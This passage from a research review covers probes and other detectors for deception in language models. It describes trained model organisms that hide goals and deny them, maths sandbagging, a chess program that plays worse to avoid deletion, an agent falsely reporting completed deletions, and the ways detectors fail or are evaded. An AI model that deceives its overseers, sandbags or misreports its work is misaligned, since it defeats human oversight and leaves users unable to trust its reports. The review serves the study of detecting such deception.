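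These scores are an upper bound on what roleplay data can achieve in this setup. Each probe's weights come only from roleplay, and the researchers scored it on target examples left out of the search. But the search needs other labelled examples of the deception the probe is meant to detect, and anyone who has those could train on them directly. The result shows that a good roleplay probe exists, but not how to find it without such examples.

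Yoo and Skapars tested whether an AI judge, GPT-5-mini, could find the useful components without target data. For each component, they gave the judge the eight roleplay responses with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and asked it to describe the contrast and rate from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. They trained a probe on the 19 components that scored 6 in both of two runs.

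| Test set | All activations | Components chosen by the judge | Components chosen with target data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trader's report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the report, the ordinary probe scored 0.706, the judge's selection 0.881, and the upper bound 0.929, so the judge's selection closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the upper bound. On sandbagging, it closed 25% of the gap. The direct question was a poor test because the ordinary probe already did well on it.

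The components that transferred don't form a single signature of deception. In Yoo and Skapars's published lists, no component appears for all three test sets, and the two insider-trading sets have none in common. This is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it may seem, because the search skips any component whose information it already has from another, so two different lists can carry much the same signal. The content of the components is more worrying. One component that the judge rated highly distinguishes denying or deflecting from giving specific details, but honest people deny things too. For both the report and sandbagging, the search also chose a component that the judge described as mainly separating talk of medical leave from talk of project status. Yoo and Skapars did not remove any component while the model was running, so we can't tell from their results whether the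 model uses these patterns to deceive.

### When the ranking comes out backwards

A further study in 2026 applied Apollo's method to five open models with between 1 and 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained one probe on roleplay, one on insider trading and one on sandbagging, then tested each probe on the other two datasets, for 30 transfers in total. The probes averaged AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from their own datasets, but the mean across the transfers was 0.468. The worst transfers were from roleplay to sandbagging, with AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273.

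With an AUROC of 0.157, the probe scores a random deceptive response above a random honest one only about 16% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its scores do separate the two groups, but in the wrong direction, as in the invented example above. Reversing them would give an AUROC of 0.843, but nobody could know to do this without labelled examples of sandbagging, and the reversed probe would fail on roleplay. Using the probe as a monitor would be worse than having none, because people would investigate the honest answers and trust the deceptive ones.

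The reversed transfers also lower the mean. Without the five from roleplay to sandbagging, the mean would be about 0.52, still close to guessing.

This test has a serious weakness as evidence about lying, because the 70-billion-parameter Llama wrote all the responses and the smaller models only processed them. The activations therefore show how a small model represents another model's answer, which it may not even recognise as wrong. The formats also differ: the roleplay data are free-form dialogue, and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers. Even the 1-billion-parameter model's probe scored at least 0.99 when trained and tested on sandbagging, which suggests that some easy cue separates the sandbagged answers from the others.

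The roleplay probe for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five models, scored 0.157 on sandbagging, whereas Yoo and Skapars obtained 0.606 using a deeper layer and a different set of labelled responses. We don't know which difference mattered, but such a choice can apparently turn a weak detector into a backwards one.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a similar reversal in Mistral Small 3.1, a larger model with 24 billion parameters. They asked the model whether it knew how to perform a hazardous task, and counted a denial as a lie if the model had shown that knowledge elsewhere. Most of their probes, trained on outright fabrications, scored between 0.12 and 0.16, although a probe trained on part of the test data reached about 0.95.

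Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents a fabrication in the opposite way from a false denial of dangerous knowledge. A simpler explanation is that such a denial resembles the polite refusals that safety training encourages, while in an honest answer the model admits to something alarming. A probe that responds to that difference could score the denials as honest regardless of how the model represents their truth. The researchers also suspect that these lies are entangled with refusals, and they acknowledge that the gap between their training and test data probably contributed to the reversal.

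They also compared fabrication, omission and exaggeration as training data. The best type depended on the test set and the layer. At an early layer, exaggeration worked best when the model had to convince a user of something false, and omission worked best when it denied having hazardous knowledge. At a deeper layer the order changed. A mixture of all three was never the best choice, so adding variety does not reliably solve the problem. The best layer also depended on the test set. Hollinsworth and colleagues address this by using probes that read six layers.

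*The Truth Was Never Gone* shows more clearly that a reversed probe can contain the right information. Truth probes trained only on compliant contexts scored near zero at the final layer, while probes trained on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. Training on the mix resolved an ambiguity in the compliant-only data about what a high score from the probe meant.

### What the training contrast teaches the probe

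Natarajan and colleagues used 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B to test how much the exact wording of the training instructions affects a probe's performance. They varied the pair of honest and dishonest instructions, the facts that the model stated, the layer, and the tokens from which they took activations. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other three choices accounted for more than 3%. These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice, though, and they had dozens of instruction pairs to draw on but only three layers.

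Probes trained with the standard pair of instructions, which tell the model to pretend to be honest or deceptive, did badly on some tests. Their AUROC was 0.374 on a dataset in which the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows, for instance while acting as a company's spokesperson. A pair that targeted dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. For sandbagging, a pair about concealment raised the AUROC from 0.518 to 0.657. Over ten datasets, the mean rose from 0.689 with the standard pair to 0.797 with the best targeted pair for each dataset.

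That improvement comes partly from selection, because Natarajan and colleagues ran all their targeted probes on each test set and reported the best one. Choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples of the target deception, as does Yoo and Skapars's search. Cooney and colleagues trained a probe on the more varied instruction data and tested it on prompted lies across 31 models. The median balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared) was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the standard probe.

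Natarajan and colleagues believe that the instructions matter so much because the probes detect an intention to deceive, whatever the topic of the lie. But in one of their scenarios, where telling the truth conflicts with loyalty to Boeing, the aircraft maker, the standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. It may have been responding instead to a departure from the assigned role. They concede that they haven't ruled out effects of the prompts' wording unrelated to the type of deception.

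von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested such alternatives directly. They took eight probes from earlier work and built datasets in which truth and some other property pull in opposite directions. To separate truth from obedience, they asked the model for 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. To separate truth from likelihood, they gave the model a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, along with examples of wrong answers, so that a false answer became the more probable continuation. They also invented characters who privately hold a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, to see whether a probe would treat agreement with the character as truth.

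All eight probes failed at least one of these three tests. A new linear probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three. This suggests that the earlier failures came at least partly from the training data, since the new probe is just as simple as the old ones.

Many of the old probes also missed false statements the model made while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, especially when the researchers placed true and false answers under the same character prompt. This is harder to interpret as a failure of lie detection. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default role, but a model playing a flat-earther may not be trying to deceive anyone.

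Roleplay probes might do better on insider trading than on sandbagging because they detect disobedience. Such a probe would flag a model that conceals a forbidden trade, but not one that sandbags because its prompt told it to. None of these experiments tested that explanation, but it fits the pattern without requiring any representation of lying.

### Retraining the whole model as a lie detector

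A linear probe is a simple classifier, so a more flexible detector might find a common core that probes miss. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a post on Anthropic's alignment blog. They fine-tuned models from the Gemma 3 family (trained them further, changing their weights) to read a transcript and answer a question such as "Did you lie?"

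The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from eight model families in 12 settings, including sycophancy, false statements under pressure and sandbagging. In one setting, a chess program learns that its operators will delete it if its rating rises above a limit, and chooses a worse move. The researchers trained on half of the lie types and tested on the rest. For the types in training, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95, but for new types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than the score from asking the original model. Combining more datasets did not help. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples and did not carry over to new types.

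Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on other forms, but hardly any detector trained on other types of lie could detect sandbagging. The exception was a detector trained on cases in which a model denies being able to do tasks with ASCII art (pictures made of text characters). It worked on the chess program, where the model also pretends to lack an ability. Overall, surface similarity between two settings predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lies did. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping to learn about severe deception from sycophancy, and more flexible detectors did not solve the problem.

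Hopkins and colleagues offer several explanations for the detectors' failures, and not all of them imply that different kinds of lies have separate mechanisms. A model may have no access to the reasons for its own answer. In one of their settings, the model chooses an option because of a star printed next to it and then gives an unrelated justification, possibly without an internal record that the star mattered. Some answers labelled as lies may be reflexes, and some prompts may change what the model believes. About a quarter of the labels changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information, so the detectors may have failed partly because the researchers had grouped different things together as lies.

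A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, reached 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompting and no fine-tuning, so the failure also doesn't mean that lies are generally hard to detect. But Qwen's success is weak evidence about whether different lies share a representation, because it could use everything in the transcript, including any pressure to lie.

### Deceiving without saying anything false

Even a perfect detector of false statements would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) describes an American court case in which an examiner asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely implied that he had never had a personal account.

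Berger first checked whether models can do this. He gave three small open models 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth to choose from, and told them to deceive without lying. The misleading truth for a question about what hippopotamuses eat, for example, was that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. After seeing two examples, Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading truth for 74 questions and Llama-3.1-8B for 67. Mistral 7B chose it for only 22, fewer than expected by chance.

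He then trained probes on thousands of plain true and false statements and applied them to the three kinds of answer. Depending on the model, the probes flagged 79% to 84% of the lies but only 47% to 57% of the misleading truths. They also flagged 18% to 28% of the honest answers, so some of their flags on misleading truths may be false alarms too.

The gap narrowed when Berger placed each training statement in a short dialogue, as the answer to a question. The new probes flagged 64% to 83% of the misleading truths, and false alarms fell to between 5% and 19%. He suggests that the dialogue may have helped the probes detect deceptiveness as well as falsehood. But many of the misleading truths don't answer the question, so the probes may have been detecting irrelevance. The test included no harmless but equally irrelevant answers to check this.

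Strategic deception often works by leaving things out. The insider-trading model can write a report that omits the tip and contains only true sentences, but if the manager asks about the tip directly, the model has to admit to using it or say something false. This may be one reason why Yoo and Skapars's roleplay probe did better on the direct question than on the report. If so, a truth probe would fail on the report because the report contains no falsehood to detect, and the failure would not show that a small lie and a concealed trade have different causes.

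### What success and failure of transfer show

A probe trained on one kind of lie may fail to detect another because the two have nothing in common, but it may also fail because it learned a quirk of its training data, used an unhelpful layer or was tested on mislabelled examples. Yoo and Skapars's work shows how to narrow this down by training a probe directly on the target data. If that probe also fails, either the labels are wrong or the information isn't there in a form the probe can use. If it succeeds, researchers can look for a better way to train on the simple lies. Only repeated failure at that would begin to suggest that the two kinds of lie lack a common direction.

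A probe's success on new kinds of lies can also be ambiguous. *Rift* (2026) describes a probe on a small Qwen model that was trained on lies about geography and perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. But every lie followed a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, while every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so the probe could have scored perfectly by detecting the game.

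The best recent evidence for transfer avoids such an obvious giveaway. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios that all contained a true fact and a question about it. The instructed scenarios told the model to be honest or to deceive, while the spontaneous ones only gave it an incentive to deceive. A probe trained on the instructed cases scored 0.918 on the spontaneous ones, and a probe trained on the spontaneous cases scored 0.999 on the instructed ones. Transfer was weaker in the direction that matters for forecasting, from simple lies to less scripted ones. The 0.918 is also somewhat optimistic, because it came from the combination of token positions that worked best on the test.

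Luikham's probes transferred less well when they had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed cases to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty correctly classified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions. This suggests that the two settings share a broad contrast between deceptive and honest answers, but not the details that distinguish one deceptive method from another. All the scenarios came from one generator and had a similar format, so the instructed and spontaneous cases were more alike than a roleplay and a forbidden trade.

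A more demanding test would apply von Klinski and colleagues' method to the trading simulation. Researchers could write a version in which the firm orders the trader to keep tips out of its reports, so that concealment follows the instructions and honesty breaks them. They could also match the length and tone of the honest and deceptive reports. If a probe trained on small lies about capital cities still scored the concealing reports higher, disobedience could not explain the scores, and the case for a shared direction would be much stronger.

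## Probes tested on lies that training has built into a model

A model that lies because a prompt told it to usually stops when the prompt is removed. Safety researchers worry more about a model that acquires a goal during training and hides it from everyone who asks. They lack confirmed examples in highly capable models, so they make their own by training a model to behave badly in some way and to deny it. They call the result a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. If a probe trained on simple lies could detect an organism's denials, this would support the idea that minor and severe lies share a direction. In 2026, two teams tested probes on many of the same organisms and got very different results.

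### When a trained lie may not be a lie

Smith and colleagues had warned in 2025 that such organisms may not be lying. Like the model trained to say that the sky is green, an organism may deny a behaviour by reflex, as part of a role or because it has come to believe the denial. One common kind of organism does badly on tests unless the prompt contains a password. It could do this by imitating a weaker model whenever the password is missing, without representing anyone as deceived. Cooney and colleagues note that the creators of five such organisms wrote that they "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

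This problem makes a probe's successes as hard to interpret as its failures. Suppose a test includes 100 honest answers and 100 denials that researchers have labelled as lies, but only 40 of the denials are real lies and the other 60 are reflexes. A perfect lie detector would flag only the 40 real lies. Its balanced accuracy would be (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%, and the researchers would conclude that it had missed most of the lies. A probe that only detects the topic of the hidden behaviour might flag all 100 denials. If the honest answers were on other topics, that probe would score 100%, higher than the perfect detector.

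Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that they hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. Many are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself. The ordinary version said it had a hidden objective, though nobody had trained it to have one. A version trained to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers admitted to a "hidden objective" but denied having a "secret objective", yet it also claimed to have a secret objective to take over the world. Such answers seem to reflect confusion more than an attempt to hide something.

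Factual lies can also be mislabeled. In one dataset, Llama is put under pressure while answering multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, and a wrong answer counts as a lie if the model answers correctly elsewhere. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key, it disagreed with the key for 34% of the samples marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checker also makes mistakes, but some of the supposed lies may be correct answers to questions whose answer key is wrong.

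### Looking for beliefs in written reasoning

To get better test cases, Cooney and colleagues built new organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters, which write out their reasoning before they answer. In a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), they described a hidden behaviour and told the model to think about it openly in its reasoning but deny it in its answers. They collected responses to about 2,000 questions under this prompt, had another model make small corrections, and then trained the Qwen model on the responses with the prompt removed. The trained model behaves much as if the instructions were still there.

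They did this for seven behaviours. One organism assumes that the user is a woman, tailors its advice accordingly, and denies knowing the user's gender. Some invent citations on AI safety, and others praise work uncritically if the user seems to be a researcher at Anthropic. The maths sandbagger fails maths questions only in English. One behaviour did not work reliably enough on the older Qwen model, which left 13 organisms.

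The researchers kept only responses in which the reasoning clearly showed the relevant belief. But they had trained the organisms on that reasoning, so an organism might repeat the belief without using it. To check, they tested the organisms on tasks outside the training data. For example, when asked to translate into French a sentence about being pleased with a trip, an organism that assumes the user is a woman used the feminine "contente". Across such tasks, the gender organisms acted on the trained belief 60% of the time on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. On 94% of new maths questions, including problems disguised as hedge-fund interview puzzles, the maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming.

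This is better evidence than a denial alone. It shows that the belief influences the organism's work, but not that the belief is active when someone asks about it directly, which is when the organism is supposed to lie.

### How the detectors fared

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors, including Apollo's linear probe. For their own *Did-You-Lie* probe, they asked the model whether it lied in its last message, then read the activations at its yes-or-no answer. They trained this probe on questions about which country a city is in, with prompts that told the model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and keep denying it. For the third detector, they asked 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect answer and looked for a pattern in the probabilities the model assigned to "yes" and "no". For the fourth, GPT-5.5 Pro read the transcript and the reasoning and rated its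 confidence that the model lied.

The researchers first tried the detectors on prompted lies about trivia, told by 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors did better on more capable models. The researchers then tried the detectors on the organisms. The table gives median results for the three detectors that use activations or output probabilities, with prompted lies by the same Qwen models for comparison.

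| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop looks worse in balanced accuracy than in AUROC because only balanced accuracy depends on a threshold. The researchers set each threshold so that the detector would flag 1% of ordinary assistant responses. If questions about hidden behaviour shift all the scores up or down, the detector may flag nearly everything or nearly nothing, even when lies still tend to score higher than honest answers. Apollo's probe had a balanced accuracy close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 shows that it could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent.

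Training may not explain every failure. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a Qwen model to hide its knowledge of the user's gender, instead of training it to, Apollo's probe and the unrelated questions still did little better than chance at their chosen thresholds. Both methods seem to fail on this kind of lie whether it is trained or prompted. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop on the organisms.

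The judge had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, well above the other detectors. But Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their selection of lies favoured the judge. They kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. Their results on prompted lies show how much the judge depends on written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 0.98 for GLM-5.1, a capable reasoning model, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason in writing before it answers.

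### Training on 163,016 examples

Hollinsworth and colleagues, at the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. They trained probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts in 28 families. Half of the transcripts contain a knowing falsehood. Most examples are simple, and the falsehoods contradict either something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Other models wrote nearly all the text, so the probes learned mostly from a model's activations as it processed text it had not written.

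About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets to which the researchers added a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?" If the first answer was a lie, "yes" is another lie and "no" is honest. If the first answer was true, the labels are reversed. So a probe can't succeed just by detecting the word "yes" or an earlier lie.

The simplest probe averages the results of linear probes at six layers. For a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, this probe has about 31,000 parameters. The most complex, the *axial probe*, is a small neural network with 7.6 million parameters. It uses the same six layers but can combine information across them and across all the words in the final exchange.

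The team tested the probes on the versions of Cooney and colleagues' seven organisms built on the newer Qwen model, and on one organism of its own. The new organism steers its answers about computer chips towards renting from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies having this goal. Two of the organisms deny promoting Bird Labs, but only one of them is lying. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe distinguished that organism's false denials from the other's true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

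Because this compares two differently trained models, something other than lying might account for the difference. A further test avoids that problem by using a single model, the Bird Labs organism, which has the goal only if its system prompt labels the user an enterprise customer. If the prompt labels the user a free customer, the organism doesn't promote Bird Labs, so its denial is true. At a threshold that flags about 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free customers. The questions and denials were the same, and only one line of the prompt differed. The enterprise label alone can't explain the result, because honest denials of other goals under the same label scored low.

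The probe still responded slightly to something other than the lie. It ranked the true denials about Bird Labs above other honest answers about 75% of the time, while a probe that responded only to lies would do so about half the time. It may react to the topic, or the free version may retain traces of the goal. But few of these denials scored high enough to cause false alarms.

Results for the other organisms were weaker. The axial probe's AUROC was at least 0.90 for four of Cooney and colleagues' organisms, but 0.81 and 0.83 for the two gender organisms and 0.63 for the maths sandbagger. Despite the mostly high AUROCs, at a false positive rate of 2% the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across all eight organisms, and only 17% for one that secretly promotes itself.

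Asking the organism whether it had told the truth worked about as well as the axial probe, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for both. After each denial, the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probability that the organism would answer "no" with the probability that it would answer "yes". An organism can therefore deny its goal in words while its output probabilities reveal the lie. The result supports the view that the organisms represent many of these denials as false, but it also suggests that the lies are not well hidden. A model that had learned to deceive strategically might be harder to detect.

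Hollinsworth and colleagues also studied falsehoods that commercial training has apparently built in. They put politically sensitive questions to models developed in China and had another model judge the answers. All four types of probe separated the clearly deceptive answers from the clearly truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98, except on the smallest model. But the test used only these extremes, leaving out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The clearly truthful answers came from 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences in topic may have helped the probes. The judge also assessed whether the answers were false, not whether the model believed otherwise.

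### What explains the conflict

The disagreement is smaller than it looks from the headline numbers. Cooney and colleagues' 0.65 is a balanced accuracy, while Hollinsworth and colleagues' 0.995 is an AUROC for a model organism that Cooney's team didn't test. The table uses AUROC for both and includes only the seven behaviours that both teams tested. The results for the Did-You-Lie probe are approximate, except for the median.

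| Hidden behaviour | Did-You-Lie probe | Axial probe | Single-layer linear probes, trained on FIBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, animal welfare, praise and self-promotion | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| Gender | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| Maths sandbagging | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Median | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.74 to 0.86 |

The medians still differ by 0.19. Model size can't explain much of this gap, since both teams used Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues averaged over two versions, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one, which might explain a little of the gap. Elsewhere in the FIBS study, probes worked much less well on smaller models with around 2 billion parameters.

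The follow-up question doesn't explain the gap either. The Did-You-Lie probe used a follow-up question, while the axial probe used the original denial in this comparison. The organism's written reasoning, which often states the hidden goal outright, was still in the conversation. But when the researchers removed the reasoning and added a follow-up question, the axial probe's median on the same seven organisms was still 0.90, so its lead over the Did-You-Lie probe doesn't depend on having the reasoning in the text.

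That version of the test also used a different scoring method. The researchers wrote the answers "yes" and "no" to "Did you respond truthfully?" themselves, and subtracted the probe's scores:

contrast = score after "yes" − score after "no"

Suppose a lie raises the score by 3 and talk of hidden goals raises it by 2. After a false denial, "yes" scores 5 and "no" scores 2, so the contrast is 3. After a true denial, "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 5, so the contrast is −3. The topic adds 2 to both scores and cancels out, which should reduce errors caused by shifts between topics. But the axial probe reached 0.94 in the direct comparison without this method, so the method can't explain its lead there.

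The probe's design accounts for more of the gap. Single-layer linear probes trained on the same FIBS data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Replacing the axial probe with the best of these would remove about half of the gap, and using the worst would remove all of it. The 0.86 is slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best layer using the test results.

Simple linear probes can still succeed. When Hollinsworth and colleagues averaged linear probes over six layers, removed the reasoning and used the contrast score, the median AUROC across the eight organisms was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for the axial probe. On the organism that assumes the user is a woman, the linear probes did better, scoring 0.90 against 0.81. This test changed the averaging, the follow-up question and the scoring together, so any of them could explain the improvement over a single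 layer. Complex probes had a clearer advantage in a test where a model followed a planted answer key and then denied that the key had influenced its answer.

The training data may explain much of the remaining difference. The Did-You-Lie probe learned from one kind of question about cities, and the FIBS probes from 28 families. The greater variety may have helped, but Hollinsworth and colleagues tested its effect separately only on sabotage. In those tests, agents follow instructions to carry out a harmful side task while working for a user. The best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980 on two benchmarks, slightly above the strongest monitors that read only the agent's actions.

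Adding more families helped little when the researchers held the number of training examples fixed. With 39,000 examples, using 28 families instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Adding more examples continued to improve the results. On this evidence, quantity matters more than variety, but the researchers didn't run the same experiment on hidden goals, where variety might matter more. The two teams also compared the lies with different kinds of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues used answers to control questions, such as whether the model knows the user's age, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used true denials of other organisms' goals. No one has yet varied these factors one at a time.

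The FIBS results show that the newer Qwen organisms' activations contained information about whether a denial was false, and that linear probes could use much of it. The earlier probes' failure in Cooney and colleagues' experiment is therefore poor evidence that trained and prompted lies lack a common direction. But FIBS also includes deception games and lies told under pressure, so success with it doesn't show that training on minor lies alone would be enough. Researchers could test this by training only on the low-stakes families.

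### The denial that the probes miss

The maths sandbagger is a difficult case for both teams. The axial probe caught only 5% of its lies at a false positive rate of 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the organism may not fully believe that it underperforms when asked about this in a conversation without maths. In its reasoning, it usually writes that it is "trained to" do badly, whereas the gender organisms write more directly that they know the user's gender.

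The researchers checked this with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing the text. The oracle's AUROC was also lowest on the maths sandbagger, but at 0.80 it was well above the probe's 0.63. The oracle reads every layer and position, so it may have found information that the probe missed.

Hollinsworth and colleagues then put a maths question and the organism's deliberately poor answer into the conversation before asking about the hidden behaviour. The probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They take this as evidence that the example made the organism aware of its behaviour, which made its denial a lie.

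Another explanation is that the poor answer itself helped the probe. Each lie in this test followed an example of the hidden behaviour, while the honest denials followed tasks related to other organisms' goals. The probe used only activations from the final exchange, but these can carry information from earlier in the conversation. A fairer comparison would put the same poor maths answer before both the lies and the honest denials.

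Treating a probe's failure as evidence that the model did not believe it was lying also risks circularity, because no failure could then count against the probe. The sandbagger often states in its reasoning that it underperforms and must deny this. If such statements aren't enough to show what the sandbagger believes, they aren't enough for the other organisms either, although both teams used them to select their lies. For the gender organisms, there is independent evidence of the belief because they acted on it when translating. Similar evidence for the sandbagger would require a task that depends on knowing about its own weakness, such as choosing whether to answer a maths question itself or pass it to another model.

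The Bird Labs organism promotes Bird Labs to enterprise customers, but someone who questioned it only as a free customer would find no hidden goal, and the probe would correctly classify its answers as honest. A low rate of detected lies in ordinary conversations therefore can't predict what a model will do in a context that activates a different goal.

All of these organisms may also be easier to catch than a model that deceives for its own reasons. Cooney and colleagues note that their method probably produces organisms that resemble models following a prompt, and that they did not train the organisms to evade detectors. A model optimised against a probe can continue to lie after the probe stops detecting it.

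### Reading another model's lies

Researchers need a model's activations to learn how it represents its own lies. Outsiders cannot access these for many commercial models, so some researchers run a transcript through an open model and probe that model instead. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did this for a benchmark in which nine models handle everyday tasks with simulated email, shopping and other applications. The tasks put the models under pressure, for instance by making a tool fail or limiting the use of a service.

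In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, then reported that it had deleted every eligible conversation. The benchmark's auditor, another model, compares such reports with the record of what the agent saw and did. It labels misleading reports as falsification, concealment or equivocation, and doesn't count admitted failures as misleading.

Zhang and colleagues replayed complete transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash, which was not one of the nine agents, and trained a linear probe for each label on its activations. Because they had few real examples of concealment and equivocation, they added dialogues that Gemini 3.8 Flash generated for this purpose. The same Gemini model served as the auditor, so the probes may partly learn what Gemini classifies as deception.

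Even a perfect score on such transcripts would not show that the probe had detected the internal state of a model that is lying. In the email task, GLM processes a record showing that the agent deleted nothing, followed by a claim that it deleted everything. GLM's activations might represent that contradiction even if GLM is only reading about a lie, so the probe might be detecting a description of falsification. The transcript would contain no such contradiction if an agent denied a hidden goal that appeared nowhere in it.

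The FIBS probes were also trained mostly on text from other models, but Hollinsworth and colleagues tested them on lies that the probed model itself had told, including denials that a reader could not identify as false from the visible text. Their success suggests that a model represents falsehood in a similar way when it processes someone else's false statement and when it makes one. If so, minor and severe lies may share the recognition that a statement is false, which an honest reader also needs.

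## Whether different lies point the same way inside a model

Transfer tests give indirect evidence about directions, because they only measure how well a probe performs. Researchers can study the directions themselves by comparing the weights of different probes, or by removing a direction and checking what information remains. A model might have one general truth direction, so that a wrong answer about Australia and a concealed trade shift its activations the same way. It might instead have a separate direction for each kind of lie, or a mixture, with some directions shared by many kinds of lie and others specific to one.

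### The search for a truth direction

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement over these views. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark reported that models represent the truth of factual statements linearly, so a single direction can separate true from false statements. But earlier that year, Levinstein and Herrmann had shown that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones, such as "Sydney is not the capital of Australia".

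According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Bürger and colleagues showed in 2024 that a probe trained only on affirmative statements learns a mix of two directions. One tracks truth in general, while the other responds to truth in opposite ways in affirmative and negated statements. The table gives invented values for both directions and the score of a probe that adds them.

| Statement | General direction | Polarity-sensitive direction | Score |
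|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital (true) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sydney is the capital (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sydney is not the capital (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Canberra is not the capital (false) | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe separates the affirmative statements perfectly but can't separate the negated ones. Adding negated statements to its training data would force it to rely on the general direction.

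Models plausibly develop such a direction because it helps them predict other people's text. In ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that can tell them apart will be better at predicting what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) studied this in a simple artificial setting, where networks first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. If large models develop a truth direction for the same reason, a model could have one without ever lying.

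Other experiments focus on the differences between lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes steering a model towards white lies or malicious ones, and towards outright lies or omissions. So the model represents these distinctions, but it could still have a common direction for lying, because a direction that contrasts white lies with malicious ones leaves out whatever they have in common.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

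Ying and colleagues propose a version of the mixture view in which some truth directions are fully general, some apply to only one domain, and others fall in between. They tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B, using true and false statements of five types: definitions ("A triangle has three sides"), facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Each type had about 1,200 statements, except ethics, which had 4,000.

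Probes trained on any one of these types transferred well to the other four. They also worked on most existing tests of strategic deception, which covered insider trading, sandbagging and roleplay. But their AUROCs were only about 0.55 on two new datasets, which the researchers call sycophantic lying and expectation-inverted lying.

For the sycophancy data, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice science questions and recorded its answers. They then asked again, adding a short biography of a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. They counted an answer as a lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's. The honest examples had the same question and biography, but the user preferred the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

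It is less clear that the switched answers were lies. One of the imaginary users is a Stanford physics professor, and Shapira and colleagues found that models give much more weight to apparently credible sources. The model may have come to believe its new answer, in which case a truth probe shouldn't flag it. Results were similar when only questions that the model had originally answered correctly were kept, but an expert could also persuade it to give up a correct answer.

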